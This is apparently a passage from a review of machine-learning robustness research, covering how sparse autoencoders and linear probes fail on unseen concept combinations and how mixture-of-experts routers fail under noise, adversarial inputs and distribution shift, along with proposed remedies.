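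In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) give evidence that sparse autoencoders can fail on new combinations of concepts because they learn the wrong directions for those concepts. The researchers trained classifiers on some combinations and tested them on others. For example, they trained on concepts 1 and 2 together and on 2 and 3 together, then tested on 1 and 3 together. In controlled experiments, a standard method that searches for the best sparse description of each input separately did no better than the autoencoders when it used their learned directions, but it worked almost perfectly with the true ones.

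Linear probes can fail on new combinations too. Even if a network stores each concept along its own direction, when there are more concepts than dimensions there may be no straight boundary between inputs with a concept and inputs without it. With a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, a method that looks for sparse descriptions needs roughly 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear probe needs roughly 20,000. A typical model has about 4,000. These figures leave out constant factors, so they only indicate the scale of the difference.

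In tests on real language models, learning better directions outperformed standard sparse autoencoders on all eight data sets for one model. In a smaller model, it was the only method without labels to beat a probe on the raw activations. But no method tested could learn good directions when there were many concepts. The right sparse features may still be robust, even though the features that current methods find often are not.

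### Mixtures of experts when the router is wrong

A mixture of experts can fail in a way that a dense network can't, because its router can choose the wrong expert. In *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, the advantage of separate experts on noisy inputs depends on correct routing. If a disturbance looks like another expert's usual input and is stronger than the real signal, the router is likely to choose that expert, and the advantage can disappear.

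An attacker can also exploit differences between experts. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) finds that the experts are the most vulnerable part of the image models it examines. Training the whole model on adversarial inputs may leave some experts weak, and the model then fails whenever the router chooses one. The paper proposes also training an expert that the router ranked just below its choice, so that a change in routing does less damage.

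*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) simulates plausible routing mistakes in language models by replacing each token's highest-ranked experts with ones from the middle of the ranking. Its training method is designed to make the model less sensitive to such mistakes. Experts that receive a moderate share of the tokens improved most. The method made the experts more equal in quality on 60,000 examples from unfamiliar benchmarks, but hardly changed their average error.

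A distribution shift can also leave the router with no expert scored clearly above the rest. *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (2026) compares a router that always uses four experts with one that uses more when its routing is uncertain and fewer when it is confident. Both used four on average, so their average computation was the same. When the inputs shifted to harder and more ambiguous ones, accuracy was 50.3% with the fixed router and 53.1% with the flexible one. Without the shift, the gap was smaller, at 52.8% and 53.7%.

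*Not Eliminate but Aggregate* (2024) addresses shortcuts that language models learn, such as treating the word "not" as a sign that two sentences disagree. Its method trains experts to pick up different patterns, with a penalty that encourages the router to send different inputs to different experts. Without the penalty, the router may use all experts equally or send nearly everything to the same few. When the data shifts, the method combines the experts' predictions instead of relying on the router's usual weights.

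These remedies make the experts less separate by training a second expert for the same input, using more experts when the router is unsure, or combining predictions from several experts. Most of the experiments compare one mixture of experts with another, so they are better evidence about how to repair routing than about whether mixtures are more robust than dense networks.
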